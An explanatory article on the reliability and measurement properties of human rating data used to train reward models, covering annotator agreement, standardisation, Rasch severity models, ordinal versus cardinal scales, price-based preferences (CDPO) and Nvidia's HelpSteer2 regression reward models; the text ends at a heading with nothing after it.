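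Coherence has a low kappa in HelpSteer2 in large part because its scores vary little. Most were near the top of the scale, and their standard deviation was 0.65, compared with 1.27 for helpfulness. Annotators were about as close on coherence as on helpfulness. The disagreement expected by chance is roughly twice the square of the standard deviation, so the final kappas imply that two annotators typically differed by about 0.7 points on coherence and 0.8 on helpfulness, or about 0.9 on both if the published standard deviations describe averages over annotators.

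The low kappa still matters for training, since the scores contain little reliable information about which of two coherent responses is more coherent. Telling annotators to be more careful might not help much, because the responses vary little in coherence. Using responses with a wider range of coherence would probably help more.

### Averaging and standardising

The simplest correction is to average several people's scores. If their errors are independent, adding annotators reduces the random error in the average. A standard formula gives the reliability of an average of $n$ scores as $nr/(1+(n-1)r)$, where $r$ is the reliability of one score. If we use HelpSteer2's initial kappa of 0.465 for helpfulness as a stand-in for $r$, the average of three scores has a reliability of about 0.72.

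Averaging does not remove errors that annotators share. If most of them like assertive text, adding more annotators will not remove that preference from the average. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026) suggest in *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* that stressful working conditions could also push many annotators' judgments in the same direction. Quality checks based on agreement would miss such a shift, because the annotators would still agree with one another. The paper proposes a way to test this hypothesis but contains no data showing that the shift occurs.

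Averaging also does not remove differences in strictness when different people rate different responses. In the example from the first section, all three annotators prefer A to B. But if only annotator 2 had rated A and only annotator 1 had rated B, both responses would have received a 3.

Standardisation per annotator deals with this by subtracting each person's average from their scores and dividing by their standard deviation:

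$$z = \frac{\text{score} - \text{annotator's average}}{\text{annotator's standard deviation}}$$

Annotator 1 has an average of 3.5 and a standard deviation of 0.5, so their 4 for A becomes (4 − 3.5)/0.5, or 1. Applied to everyone, the formula gives:

| | A, raw | A, standardised | B, raw | B, standardised |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Annotator 1 | 4 | 1 | 3 | −1 |
| Annotator 2 | 3 | 1 | 2 | −1 |
| Annotator 3 | 4 | 1 | 1 | −2 |

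The annotators now agree exactly about A. They still disagree about B because annotator 3 gave it a score that was unusually low even for that annotator. If the only ratings available were annotator 2's rating of A and annotator 1's rating of B, the standardised scores would also put the responses in the right order.

In the student translation study, standardisation raised alpha between annotators from 0.231 to 0.282. It did not change how well students agreed with themselves, since both of a student's scores for a translation go through the same formula. If self-consistency limits alpha between annotators to about 0.40, standardisation closed less than a third of the gap. The rest must come from something other than some students scoring higher or lower than others, or using a wider or narrower range of the scale.

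Standardisation assumes that annotators rated comparable sets of responses. Annotator 2's low average might mean that they are strict or that they rated a batch of poor responses. If the responses were poor, the scores were right and standardising would inflate them. Assigning responses to annotators at random makes this error less likely, provided each person rates enough of them.

Small samples are a serious problem in practice. Conference reviewers score only a handful of papers each, so their average scores are poor estimates of how strict they are. Wang and Shah (2018), in *Your 2 is My 1, Your 3 is My 9*, quote John Langford, a programme chair of the 2012 machine learning conference ICML, who tried normalising reviewers' scores and "generally found it significantly harmful".

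Standardising is harder when an annotator's ratings cluster at the top of a bounded scale. If an annotator gives nineteen 4s and one 3, their average is 3.95 and their standard deviation is 0.22, so the 3 becomes −4.4. That score could be a strong signal of a bad response or the result of a misclick. If an annotator gives only 4s, the standard deviation is zero and the standardised score is undefined. Standardised scores also lose the meaning of the scale's anchors, because a 1 now means "better than this person's average" instead of "extremely helpful".

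### Estimating how strict each annotator is

A severity model estimates response quality and annotator strictness together. If an annotator's average is low and other annotators also gave the same responses low scores, the model can attribute the low average to the responses rather than to strictness. This requires enough shared responses to link the annotators, either directly or through a chain of other annotators.

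The usual choice is the many-facet Rasch model, which comes from educational testing. In *Rating the Raters*, Sachdeva and Boudol (2026) describe it in a form that, with slightly different symbols, is:

$$\log \frac{P(\text{score} = k)}{P(\text{score} = k-1)} = \theta - \delta - \rho - \tau_k$$

The left side is the logarithm of the odds that an annotator gives a score of $k$ instead of the score just below it. These odds rise with the quality $\theta$ of the response and fall with the difficulty $\delta$ of scoring highly on the attribute, the severity $\rho$ of the annotator, and the threshold $\tau_k$ for that step of the scale.

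For example, a response might have a quality of 1, on an attribute with a difficulty of 0 and a threshold of 0.5 between a 3 and a 4. For a lenient annotator with a severity of −0.5, the log-odds of a 4 over a 3 are 1, so the odds are about 2.7 to 1. For a strict annotator with a severity of 1, the log-odds are −0.5 and the odds are about 0.6 to 1. Their expected scores differ even though they are judging the same quality.

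Researchers can use the model's estimates to calculate the score that an annotator of average severity would give a response. *Towards Self-Referential Analytic Assessment*, a 2026 paper on language learners' writing, calls this the "fair average" and uses it as the reference score for each essay. *Evaluating LLM-as-a-Judge Beyond Score Alignment* (2026) applies the same kind of model to human ratings of summaries on several quality dimensions.

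Another check is whether the thresholds rise with the score. If they don't, people are probably not using the points as the designer intended. The creators of the Measuring Hate Speech corpus, for which 11,143 people labelled 50,070 social media comments, reduced a five-point question about genocide to two points because its thresholds didn't work for human annotators.

Measuring agreement alone may not reveal this fault. When Sachdeva and Boudol had nine language models answer the corpus's original questions, alpha was 0.758 on the question about violence, but that question's thresholds were out of order.

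The model normally makes the strong assumption that a person is equally severe on every response and at every point in the sequence. It therefore doesn't fit an annotator who is strict about medical answers but lenient about poems, or one who becomes harsher after a long day. *Dynamic Extended Generalized Many-Facet Rasch Model* (2026) aims to address both limits. A single severity number also can't describe annotator 3 in the example, who spreads scores twice as widely as the others, and standardisation handles that difference better. These studies concern evaluation and testing, so they don't establish whether correcting for severity produces a better reward model.

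### When annotators' scales are unknown

Wang and Shah made much weaker assumptions about how people use a scale. They assumed that each reviewer turns quality into a score through an unknown function, which can have any shape as long as it always gives a better item a higher score. One reviewer's step from 2 to 3 might cover the same difference in quality as another's step from 1 to 9.

Many researchers believed that, in this situation, only each reviewer's ranking is useful. If two reviewers each score a different item, there are no rankings, and the obvious baseline for picking the better item is a coin flip. Wang and Shah proved that no fixed rule based on the scores can do better than a coin flip in every case. For example, suppose true qualities lie between 0 and 1, one reviewer reports them exactly, and the other adds 1. The second reviewer's item always gets the higher score, so if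 the items are assigned at random, choosing the item with the higher score is right only half the time.

Their solution is to choose the higher-scored item with a probability that depends on the gap between the scores, $g$:

$$P(\text{choose the higher-scored item}) = \frac{1 + w(g)}{2}, \qquad \text{for example } w(g) = \frac{g}{1+g}$$

In this example, the two items have true qualities of 0.8 and 0.3. If the generous reviewer gets the better item, the scores are 1.8 and 0.3, a gap of 1.5, and the rule picks the better item 80% of the time. If the generous reviewer gets the worse item, the scores are 0.8 and 1.3, a gap of 0.5, and the rule picks the better item a third of the time. The average is about 57%, compared with 50% for a random choice. The rule does better than chance because generosity and quality add up when they favour the same item and partly cancel when they don't, so the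 gap tends to be larger when the better item has the higher score.

Wang and Shah showed that when separate groups rate the two items, comparing the mean or median scores isn't guaranteed to beat a coin flip, however large the groups are, but applying their random rule to pairs of scores and taking a majority vote is. They also proved that when reviewers each score two items from a longer list and every true order is equally likely, a related method beats any method based only on rankings.

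Despite its guarantee, the random rule loses much accuracy when the reviewers are already well calibrated. In a simulation with two perfectly calibrated reviewers, choosing the higher score would always be right, but the random rule cut the error rate of guessing by only about 25%. With one biased reviewer, it cut the error rate by about 9%.

The theory also fits short rating scales badly because it requires better items to get strictly higher scores, while annotators using a scale from 0 to 4 give many responses of unequal quality the same score. Wang and Shah had peer review and careful laboratory tests in mind, and they warned that hurried crowd workers might give scores that don't match their own rankings. Their result is best read as a proof that scores can contain more information than rankings even when nobody knows how people use the scale, and it doesn't provide a ready-made correction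 for reward data.

### Ratings that taught a model nothing

These corrections can only help if the ratings contain information about quality. In the eBay translation study, Kreutzer and colleagues found almost none in 148,000 star ratings. When shoppers hovered over a translated title, they saw the original title and an invitation to rate the translation out of five stars, with no instructions about what the stars meant.

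Three bilingual annotators checked the ratings by scoring 1,000 of the translations again, using written guidelines. Their averages had a correlation of −0.05 with the shoppers' averages. For the Spanish title of a packet of bean seeds, for example, the shoppers' average was 1 star and the annotators' was 4.66. The annotators also agreed poorly with one another, with a Fleiss' kappa of 0.12. This unweighted measure understates their agreement a bit because it treats a 4 and a 5 as a complete disagreement, but that can't explain the lack of correlation with the shoppers' averages.

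Another three annotators reviewed 2,000 of the shoppers' ratings and, by majority vote, agreed with 42.3% of them. They tended to agree with the high ratings and disagree with the low ones, which fits the suspicion that some shoppers were marking down the product or the purchase.

The training results were just as poor. The translation system scored 28.38 BLEU before learning from feedback and 28.19 after training with the star ratings as rewards. It scored 28.19 again when the researchers shuffled the ratings among the translations. A version that added a reward model reached 28.41, well within the variation between runs. The reward model's predictions had a correlation of only 0.12 with the real star ratings. The same design reached 0.88 when it learned from simulated scores based on BLEU, so the design itself could learn.

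The researchers then used the ratings as a filter and trained the system to imitate only translations with five stars. This raised BLEU to 34.35, but training on a random selection of the same size gave 34.16, and training on all the translations gave 34.47, so the system had benefited from seeing product titles regardless of their ratings.

A useful test for any rating dataset is to shuffle the ratings and train a model on them. If the model learns as much from the shuffled ratings as from the real ones, having many ratings does not make the dataset reliable. Standardising each person's ratings would probably not have fixed the eBay data, because the method needs many ratings from each person and can't separate their opinion of a translation from their opinion of the product.

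### When filtering removes legitimate disagreement

Suppose five annotators rate a response 4, 4, 4, 1 and 1. A rule that keeps the three closest scores will record a unanimous 4. This is an improvement if the two low-scoring annotators misread the prompt. It is a mistake if they spotted a factual error that the others missed, and it hides a real difference of opinion if they found the response offensive.

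Filtering by agreement assumes that the majority is right, or at least that the minority is careless. This assumption is easiest to defend when the anchors set a clear standard. Even for HelpSteer2, though, Wang and colleagues allowed ratings to differ by up to two points because some disagreement reflects personal preference. The assumption is harder to defend for questions of value. *Hidden Consensus* (2026) argues that pooling ratings on these questions determines which valid interpretations a reward model can still learn from.

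Filtering by self-consistency is fairer to people with unusual views, since they can stay in the data if they apply those views consistently. In the student study, Kreutzer and colleagues kept only the 8 of 16 students whose ratings were most self-consistent, and alpha between annotators rose from 0.282 to 0.506. In a later overview, however, Kreutzer and colleagues warned that discarding rated outputs is undesirable when feedback is scarce or costly.

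Filtering out annotators whose own ratings are inconsistent can still change the majority's verdict. Ghafouri and colleagues examined PluriHarms, a dataset in which people rated how harmful prompts were from 0 to 100. Annotators who were less consistent than the median gave harm scores 13 points lower on average than the rest. Removing highly inconsistent annotators changed whether the majority judged a prompt harmful for 18.6% of prompts.

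The researchers interpret this as evidence that inconsistency biases the ratings towards leniency. The limits of the scale might partly explain the result. Someone who gives 100 to almost every dangerous prompt has little room to be inconsistent, while someone who uses the middle of the scale has room to vary in both directions. In that case, the filter would favour people who give extreme scores, whether or not their judgment is better. Ghafouri and colleagues leave open whether such filtering improves a reward model.

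In *Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment*, Ali, Zhao and colleagues (2025) trained models to test several ways of handling disagreement among annotators. They had 1,095 people in the United States and Germany use five-point scales to rate responses to prompts about gender. Annotators disagreed on 85% of the responses, counting differences of even a single point. Men rated responses as 18% less toxic than women did. But women also disagreed among themselves about toxicity, as did men, with an alpha of 0.38 in each group.

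The researchers prepared the toxicity ratings in five ways and used each version to fine-tune seven language models. They used Direct Preference Optimization, which trains a model on preferences without a separate reward model. The average changes in toxicity, compared with the models before fine-tuning, were:

| Treatment of disagreement | Change in toxicity |
|---|---|
| Keep every rating | −0.242 |
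| Average the ratings | −0.229 |
| Majority vote | −0.158 |
| Use the first annotator only | −0.146 |
| Keep only unanimous cases | −0.039 |

Ali and colleagues conclude that disagreement between annotators contains useful information. The poor result for unanimous cases is weak evidence for this, because requiring unanimity discards about 85% of the responses, and the model may have had too little data. Averaging provides better evidence, because it reduced toxicity much more than using the first annotator's score, even though both methods leave one score per response. Averaging also did about as well as keeping every rating, so the experiment supports using everyone's scores but not any particular way of preserving the differences between them. GPT-4o-mini scored the toxicity of the final outputs and agreed with human experts 85% of the time, so the ranking of the methods also depends on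 how one model scores toxicity.

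## What does a score on a bounded scale measure?

Suppose a policy's score on one prompt rises from 1 to 2 and its score on another falls from 4 to 3. Its mean score stays the same. An unchanged mean is correct here only if the two steps are equally large and a point on the first prompt matters as much as a point on the second. Annotators could agree on every score even if neither condition were true.

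### Levels of measurement

The usual vocabulary for this problem comes from the psychologist S. S. Stevens. In 1932 the British Association for the Advancement of Science appointed a committee to decide whether human sensation can be measured, and after seven years its members still disagreed. Stevens replied in *On the Theory of Scales of Measurement* (1946) that there are several kinds of measurement. He sorted scales into four levels according to which changes to the numbers preserve the information they record.

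| Level | What the numbers record | Changes that do no harm | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nominal | Which item or group is which | Any one-to-one swap | Numbers on football shirts |
| Ordinal | Order | Any change that keeps the order | Hardness of minerals |
| Interval | Order and the size of differences | Adding a constant, or multiplying by a positive one | Temperature in Celsius |
| Ratio | Order, differences and ratios | Multiplying by a positive constant | Length |

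A score is cardinal if the distances between its values are meaningful, which requires at least an interval scale. The HelpSteer anchors make it clear that a 4 for helpfulness is better than a 3, but not that the step from "useless" to "borderline unhelpful" is as large as the step from "mostly helpful" to "extremely helpful". By Stevens's test the scores are therefore ordinal, so they allow a median but not a mean. Stevens tolerated averaging ordinal scores because "in numerous instances it leads to fruitful results", but he warned that the averages are wrong to the extent that the steps are unequal.

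Researchers who evaluate generated text rarely discuss whether the steps on a rating scale are equal. Ethayarajh and Jurafsky (2022), in *The Authenticity Gap in Human Evaluation*, cite a survey in which 31 of 38 papers that used Likert scales treated the steps as equal, and only one gave a reason. Wang and colleagues called the HelpSteer2 scores ordinal when explaining why they chose weighted kappa. But they used squared weights in that kappa and squared error to train their reward models, and both choices assume equal steps.

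### How relabelling can reverse a ranking

In a hypothetical example, two policies answer the same four prompts and an annotator rates the answers from 0 to 4:

| | Prompt 1 | Prompt 2 | Prompt 3 | Prompt 4 | Mean | Mean if the top point counts as 3.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Policy X | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3.00 | 3.00 |
| Policy Y | 4 | 4 | 4 | 1 | 3.25 | 2.88 |

Changing the top label from 4 to 3.5 keeps the points in the same order, so the new labels are as good as the old ones on an ordinal scale. But the change gives X the higher mean instead of Y. The new labels make the top step half as large as the others, which would be reasonable if improving a good answer matters less than improving a poor one. X has the higher mean whenever the top step is less than two thirds as large as each of the others.

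If, for every point on the scale, one policy has at least as many scores at or above that point as the other, no relabelling that keeps the order can put it behind. Neither policy meets this condition here, because Y has more 4s and X has more scores of 2 or above.

Ethayarajh and Jurafsky point out that standardising each annotator's scores can't repair unequal steps, because it shifts and stretches the whole scale evenly. *Accounting for Bias Enables Sustainable LLM Evaluation* (2026) warns that treating ordinal scores as interval data produces systematic reversals that more data won't remove. It recommends the many-facet Rasch model, whose thresholds needn't be equally spaced. But that model measures distances in log-odds, and equal steps in log-odds needn't be equal steps in value.

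### How unequal are the steps in practice?

The dispute over averaging ordinal scores has lasted almost a century, according to *Better Assumptions, Stronger Conclusions* (2026), which argues for ordinal regression, a method that uses only the order of the points. The case for averaging is that it usually works. In *Nominal, Ordinal, Interval, and Ratio Typologies Are Misleading*, Velleman and Wilkinson (1993) wrote that statisticians have generally rejected Stevens's restrictions because the forbidden methods so often give useful results. They quote Louis Guttman, who said that an analyst needs a loss function suited to the problem, not permission to use a method. By Guttman's reasoning, squared error is justified for a reward model if minimising it leads to policies that people prefer.

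The best evidence on the size of the problem comes from research on life satisfaction. Kaiser and Lepinteur (2025), in *Measuring the Unmeasurable*, asked 1,127 people in the United States and Britain to rate their satisfaction from 0 to 10. Respondents then moved sliders along a line so that the distances between the points matched how they had understood the scale. The researchers summarised each person's spacing with the formula

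$$C = \frac{\text{standard deviation of the gaps between points}}{\text{largest standard deviation possible}}$$

A value of 0 means equal gaps, and a value of 1 means that a single gap covers the whole scale. The average was 0.17 in their preferred analysis, and about 36% of respondents said they had wanted the gaps to be equal. Kaiser and Lepinteur call this mild, which is a little generous, since sliders left in their random starting positions would have averaged about 0.3. But other methods, such as comparing people's ratings of their own height with their actual height, mostly gave values between 0.12 and 0.17.

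They then reproduced 28,522 estimates from 73 economics papers on wellbeing to test which depended on equal spacing. With any relabelling that keeps the order, about 60% of the estimates could change sign. With relabellings no more uneven than people's average use of the scale, about 25% could. Among the main estimates statistically significant at the 5% level, almost none could. The relative sizes of effects were much more sensitive to relabelling than their signs. For example, the estimated importance of unemployment compared with income varied substantially even under plausible relabellings.

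The relabelling in the example above has a $C$ of 0.14, so even below-average unevenness can reverse the ranking of two closely matched policies. A large and consistent difference over many prompts should survive, which is a good reason to treat mean ratings as approximately cardinal when comparing whole policies. Reinforcement learning is more demanding because it trades gains on some responses against losses on others. These trade-offs depend on the relative sizes of differences in ratings, which Kaiser and Lepinteur found to be fragile.

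Life satisfaction is also very different from the quality of a chatbot's answer, and a detailed anchor at every point could make the steps either more equal or less equal. Developers could test this by giving the slider task to their own annotators.

### What happens at the ends of the scale

Velleman and Wilkinson noted that percentages fit none of Stevens's levels of measurement well, because adding a constant can push them past 0 or 100. Bounded ratings have the same limits. A ceiling effect occurs when a response already meets the description of the top point, so further improvement can't raise its score. A floor effect is the same problem at the bottom of the scale, where a helpfulness score of 0 could describe an answer that is merely useless or one that would injure anyone who followed it.

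HelpSteer2's coherence scores show a ceiling effect. Their mean rose from 3.30 in the first HelpSteer dataset to 3.64 out of 4 as the models that wrote the responses improved. If the scores are whole numbers, at least 64% of them must be 4s. Two randomly chosen responses would then both have a 4 at least 41% of the time, and their scores would not show which was more coherent. A pairwise comparison could still record a preference between them. In reinforcement learning, this crowding weakens the training signal near the top of the scale.

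Ties are unavoidable even without crowding. *Beyond correlation* (2024) points out that when 100 items receive scores from 1 to 5, at least 20% of them must share the same score. In the best case, with 20 items on each point, 950 of the 4,950 possible pairs are ties.

Rounding can reverse a ranking even when the steps are equal. Ethayarajh and Jurafsky imagine an annotator who judges quality on a continuous scale from 0 to 5 and rounds up to the next whole number. Suppose one system writes two texts with a quality of 2.9, which both get a 3, and another writes texts with qualities of 2.1 and 3.1, which get a 3 and a 4. The second system has the higher mean score, 3.5 to 3, although its true mean is lower, 2.6 to 2.9. This can happen only when the true means are less than one point apart, but new models are often only slightly better than old ones. Over many varied texts, the two systems'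 rounding errors will often be similar and cancel out. This is less likely near the ceiling, where both systems' texts may all get the top score even though one system is better.

The same researchers had annotators rate stories by people and by four sizes of GPT-3, an OpenAI language model. They expected five preferences, such as a larger model over the next smaller one, but ratings on a five-point scale recovered only two. When annotators instead read samples from two systems and estimated how likely they were to prefer one to the other, the results matched all five. The two methods differ in several ways, so rounding may not explain why the ratings missed the other three.

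Making the top point harder to reach restores the resolution lost to a ceiling effect, but a new 4 then no longer means the same as an old one. Annotators might also raise their standards without being told to as models improve. Mean helpfulness rose only from 2.79 to 2.87 between the two HelpSteer datasets, even though the second used stronger models. The prompts and annotators also changed, so it is impossible to tell whether standards rose.

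### Does a point mean the same on every prompt?

Wang and colleagues claimed that regression has the advantage of producing rewards that can be compared across prompts. With a regression reward model trained on HelpSteer2, they said, a response with a reward of 4 on one prompt is better than a response with a reward of 2 on another. This is not necessarily true of Bradley-Terry rewards. Their zero point is arbitrary, and it can differ between prompts because the model learns only from comparisons within a prompt.

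Scores on a bounded scale are comparable across prompts in the sense that the anchors are the same for every prompt. This is of limited help in choosing a policy, which requires comparing the sizes of improvements. If every response to a prompt gains 10 points, every policy's total rises by 10 and their order stays the same. The anchors describe how well a response serves its prompt, not how much the prompt matters, so a limerick and an answer about a child's fever can both go from a 2 to a 4 even if one improvement is much more important.

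Whitfill and Slocum (2025) proved in *Beyond Ordinal Preferences* that no algorithm trained only on ordinal comparisons can always find the model that a developer would prefer. Their proof uses two models, each better than the other on one of two prompts, and two developers who disagree about which prompt matters more. Both developers would choose the same response to each prompt, so they would supply the same data. The algorithm must then pick the same model for both developers, and one of them would have preferred the other model.

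In their illustration, one model corrects a dangerous medical error, an improvement worth 100, and another improves the style of two answers, with each improvement worth 0.2. The second model wins two of the three comparisons.

A Bradley-Terry model infers the distance between two responses from how often people choose each one, but Whitfill and Slocum argue that frequency is a poor guide to importance. Nearly everyone would prefer an answer with a spelling mistake corrected, or one with dangerous medical advice removed, to the original, so the model would treat the two improvements as equally large. Most datasets also contain only one comparison per pair, so they don't show how often people would choose each response.

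The theorem is correct but narrower than it first appears. It rules out an algorithm that is right in every possible case, but an algorithm could still be usually right. The theorem also covers only comparisons between responses to the same prompt. The question "Would you rather fix the medical answer or both style problems?" is also ordinal, and the answer would resolve the example. Whitfill and Slocum suggest that future work could infer cardinal values from choices between lotteries.

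Whitfill and Slocum's paper appears to have received no published reply. *Distortion of AI Alignment* (2025) studies a related problem, the loss in average utility when users want different things and training uses only their comparisons. Whitfill and Slocum assume a single preference, the developer's, so the problem they describe would remain even if all users agreed.

### Would ratings solve the problem?

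Whitfill and Slocum dismiss Likert scales in one sentence because a score of 1 out of 5 isn't meaningfully five times less good than a 5, but their theory doesn't require ratios between scores to be meaningful. They prove that rewards still represent the same preferences over models after multiplying them all by the same positive number or adding a different constant for each prompt, and adding a constant can change the ratios. An interval scale would be enough if it were comparable across prompts, so that an improvement of four points on one prompt was worth four improvements of one point on the same prompt or others.

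A bounded scale limits how much any one improvement can count. On a scale from 0 to 4, correcting even the worst medical error adds at most four points, so five one-point improvements in style would outweigh it. Ratings would still give the right result in Whitfill and Slocum's example if the medical answer went from 0 to 4 and the two style changes each went from 3 to 4, since four points outweigh two. But the medical correction in their example is worth 500 times as much as one style change, and no five-point scale with equal steps can represent that ratio.

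### Prices instead of points

Their alternative is to measure preferences in money. Annotators saw two responses, chose the better one and entered the most they would pay to get it instead of the other. Five annotators, a mix of undergraduates and freelancers, made more than 25,000 of these judgments on conversations from Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare chatbots, and from a dataset by the AI company Anthropic. Naming a price reportedly took only 6–10% longer than choosing.

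In an example with a high price, one response explained common data structures and the other was a spreadsheet error message. In an example with a low price, both responses correctly explained the term "nuclear family". Both prices are sensible, but a rating scale would easily separate the same cases.

Whitfill and Slocum adapted Direct Preference Optimization (DPO) to these data. Ordinary DPO trains a model on which of two responses was preferred. Their version, CDPO, trains the model so that the difference between its implied rewards for the two responses matches the price.

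On pairs kept out of training, CDPO's squared error in predicting prices was 55.92% lower than DPO's. The comparison favours CDPO because only CDPO had learned from prices. A model trained on star ratings would also predict star ratings better than a model trained on something else. Squared error also penalises a model whose reward differences are too large or too small overall, even if it ranks every improvement correctly. A better test would be to shuffle the prices while keeping the winners, much as Kreutzer and colleagues shuffled the eBay ratings. If the error stayed low, the individual prices would have added little.

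The Bradley-Terry model assumes a logistic curve for choices between two given responses, but it makes no assumption about how large the differences are across a whole dataset. The researchers also argued that the model must be wrong because the prices did not follow a logistic distribution, but that finding does not contradict the model.

Three further experiments tested whether prices lead to better models. One used pairs of models that differed on only three prompts, so annotators could say which model they preferred overall. CDPO favoured the preferred model in 90.3% of 401 cases, compared with 83.3% for DPO. This experiment provides the most direct support for the theory because it tests the kind of trade-off that comparisons miss. The result still needs replicating, since Whitfill and Slocum had piloted several set-ups and expanded this one after seeing promising results.

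Another experiment replaced people with a reward model. CDPO was given the exact differences in reward, while DPO was given only the winner of each comparison, and CDPO's average reward was 50% higher. Exact differences are much better data than any person can give, so the result shows how much cardinal feedback could help without human error.

The final experiment trained a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model on the human prices. The table shows how often each method implied a higher reward for the response that annotators preferred. Guessing would give 50%. Beta is the coefficient that controls how close the model stays to its starting version.

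| | Beta 0.01 | Beta 0.1 | Beta 0.25 |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 50.0% | 51.1% | 34.0% |
| CDPO | 65.0% | 51.6% | 34.0% |
| DPO, pairs weighted by price | 47.2% | 52.8% | 22.8% |
| CDPO, pairs weighted by price | 75.6% | 56.7% | 28.2% |

CDPO did better than DPO at every setting when higher-priced improvements counted for more, which is what it was designed to do. But on the unweighted measure, both methods were close to chance in the main experiment, which used a beta of 0.1, and well below chance with a beta of 0.25. On Arena-Hard, a benchmark of difficult prompts, CDPO beat GPT-4's answers 5.9% of the time and DPO beat them 3.8% of the time. Whitfill and Slocum describe this as almost 55% more wins, but the difference is 2.1 percentage points, reported without error bars. Scores on three tests of knowledge and reasoning differed by at most 0.4 points.

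These experiments give some support to the idea that the size of a preference is useful, but because none of them included ratings, they can't show that a price measures it better than a difference between two scores does.

### Is money a better scale?

Dollar amounts have equal steps and a true zero, but the value people attach to them may not. Whitfill and Slocum assume that each extra dollar is worth the same to a given person, which is reasonable for small sums. This doesn't make a dollar worth the same to a student as to a wealthy professional, so the researchers propose dividing each annotator's prices by that annotator's standard deviation. Comparing the results across annotators then requires the same assumption as comparing standardised ratings, that everyone judged comparable material. The researchers also tried labels that weren't prices, setting the value of one reference improvement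 to 1 and having annotators value others relative to it.

Annotators did not have to pay the prices they stated. Whitfill and Slocum cite a 2005 meta-analysis to support the view that stated and real payments are not very different. Exaggeration would do no harm if annotators inflated every price by the same proportion, because multiplying all rewards by a constant doesn't change which model is best, but it would if they exaggerated more for medical answers than for jokes. They were also pricing answers to other people's questions, and a correct diagnosis is worth much more to the patient than to a freelancer paid $15 an hour to read it.

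Prices can have floors and ceilings too. *PRISM-X* asked participants what they would pay for a weekly subscription to each of several models, using a slider from $0 to $10, although it could not supply real subscriptions. The median bid was $2.50, and 18.2% of bids were $0. A participant who would have paid to avoid a model could bid no less than $0, the same as one who found it worthless.

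## How does a reward model learn from ratings?

A reward model usually learns from ratings by regression. It predicts the scores on the assumption that a 3 is halfway between a 2 and a 4.

### Predicting a score

Developers start with a trained language model. As it reads, its last layer produces a long list of numbers that summarises the text so far, and a final step normally turns this list into probabilities for the next word. For a reward model, developers replace that step with a linear layer, which multiplies each number in the list by a weight and adds up the results. It does this once per attribute, with different weights each time:

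$$\hat{y}_m = w_m \cdot h + b_m$$

Here $h$ is the list of numbers the model computes at the end of the response, $w_m$ holds the weights for attribute $m$, $b_m$ is a constant, and $\hat{y}_m$ is the predicted score. In Nemotron-4 340B, the language model behind Nvidia's largest reward model of 2024, the list has 18,432 numbers. Predicting five attributes therefore adds about 92,000 weights to the model's 340 billion.

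During training, the algorithm squares the difference between each predicted score and the actual score, averages the squares, and adjusts the model's weights to reduce this mean squared error. In the running example, the annotators' mean ratings were 3.67 for A and 2.00 for B. If the model predicts 3.4 and 2.3, the squared errors are about 0.07 and 0.09, and their mean is about 0.08. The next adjustment pushes the prediction for A up and the one for B down, each in proportion to its error.

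Each response contributes to this loss separately, so a small loss doesn't guarantee the right order. Suppose two responses have ratings of 3 and 3.33. Predictions of 3.3 and 3.0 put them in the wrong order but give a loss of only 0.10. Predictions of 2 and 2.33 put them in the right order but give a loss of 1. The second pair would have the lower loss in Bradley-Terry training, where the loss depends only on the difference between the two predictions.

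Developers can train on the average rating or on every annotator's rating. The best prediction is the same either way, because

$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} (\hat{y}-y_i)^2 = (\hat{y}-\bar{y})^2 + \text{variance of the ratings}$$

where $y_i$ is one annotator's rating and $\bar{y}$ is the average. With individual ratings, the loss in the example rises from 0.08 to 0.525. The extra 0.44 comes from disagreement among the annotators, and no prediction can remove it.

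This means that a divisive response can get the same predicted rating as a mediocre one. If half the annotators rate a response 0 and half rate it 4, the best prediction is 2, the same as if everyone had rated it 2. The loss is 4 in the first case and 0 in the second, but no other single prediction would lower either. Training a policy on these predictions therefore does not favor the mediocre response over the one that half the annotators found useless.

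### Predictions outside the scale

A linear layer can produce any number, including one that is not on the scale. Suppose that one number in the list tracks how thorough a response is, and the model has learned to predict 1 + 1.5 × thoroughness. A thoroughness of 2 gives a prediction of 4, the top of the scale, and a thoroughness of 2.4 gives 4.6.

Developers can prevent this with a sigmoid output, which squeezes any number $u$ into the range of the scale:

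$$\hat{y} = \frac{4}{1+e^{-u}}$$

A $u$ of 0 gives a prediction of 2. Raising $u$ to 2, 4 and 6 gives 3.52, 3.93 and 3.99, so the prediction gets closer to 4 but never reaches it.

A sigmoid output pushes the scores of good responses close together, adding to any ceiling effect in the ratings themselves. A linear output can score a response above everything the annotators saw, which is useful if the response really is better and harmful if it just has more of some feature that correlated with high scores. Wang and colleagues used a linear layer for HelpSteer2. They describe its predictions as ranging from 0 to 4, which is the range of the training data, but the layer can predict values outside it.

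### Nvidia's reward models

Wang and colleagues trained two regression reward models on HelpSteer2, one built on Meta's Llama 3 70B and one on Nemotron-4 340B. They trained each model on the roughly 20,000 rated training responses twice, in batches of 128, and kept the version with the lowest error on responses held back from training.

RewardBench, the benchmark of paired responses, has 2,985 tasks in four main categories. In June 2024, the results were:

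| | Overall | Chat | Chat-Hard | Safety | Reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nemotron-4 340B, HelpSteer2 | 92.0 | 95.8 | 87.1 | 91.5 | 93.7 |
| Llama 3 70B, HelpSteer2 | 88.8 | 91.3 | 80.3 | 92.8 | 90.7 |
| Llama 3 70B, Open Assistant | 79.1 | 91.3 | 59.2 | 76.0 | 89.9 |
| Llama 3 70B, HH-RLHF | 73.9 | 94.4 | 54.6 | 81.2 | 65.6 |

The 340-billion-parameter model scored highest overall of any model at the time. Its biggest lead was in Chat-Hard, which tests whether a model can tell a good response from a better one. The two datasets at the bottom of the table are larger collections of human judgments, and Anthropic's HH-RLHF has over 160,000 comparisons. The results show that about 10,000 carefully rated pairs could be more useful than a much larger, noisier dataset. The results are weaker evidence for regression as a method, because the prompts, responses and annotators also differed.

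NVIDIA's *Nemotron-4 340B Technical Report* (2024) claims that regression on several attributes separates real helpfulness from irrelevant features, such as length, better than training on preference pairs does. Wang and colleagues reason that a model that also has to predict verbosity can learn to represent length separately from quality.

The argument is plausible but incomplete. If annotators gave answers higher helpfulness scores for being long, the helpfulness output will reproduce that bias even when the model has a separate verbosity output. Separate outputs help mainly because they let developers subtract the length bias when combining the scores.

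Absolute predictions can also help compare the difficulty of prompts. NVIDIA had another language model answer two sets of prompts, one generated by a model and one from real users, and compared the predicted helpfulness of the answers. The average was lower for the real prompts, so NVIDIA concluded that they were harder. This inference requires scores that are comparable across prompts.

### One reward from several attributes

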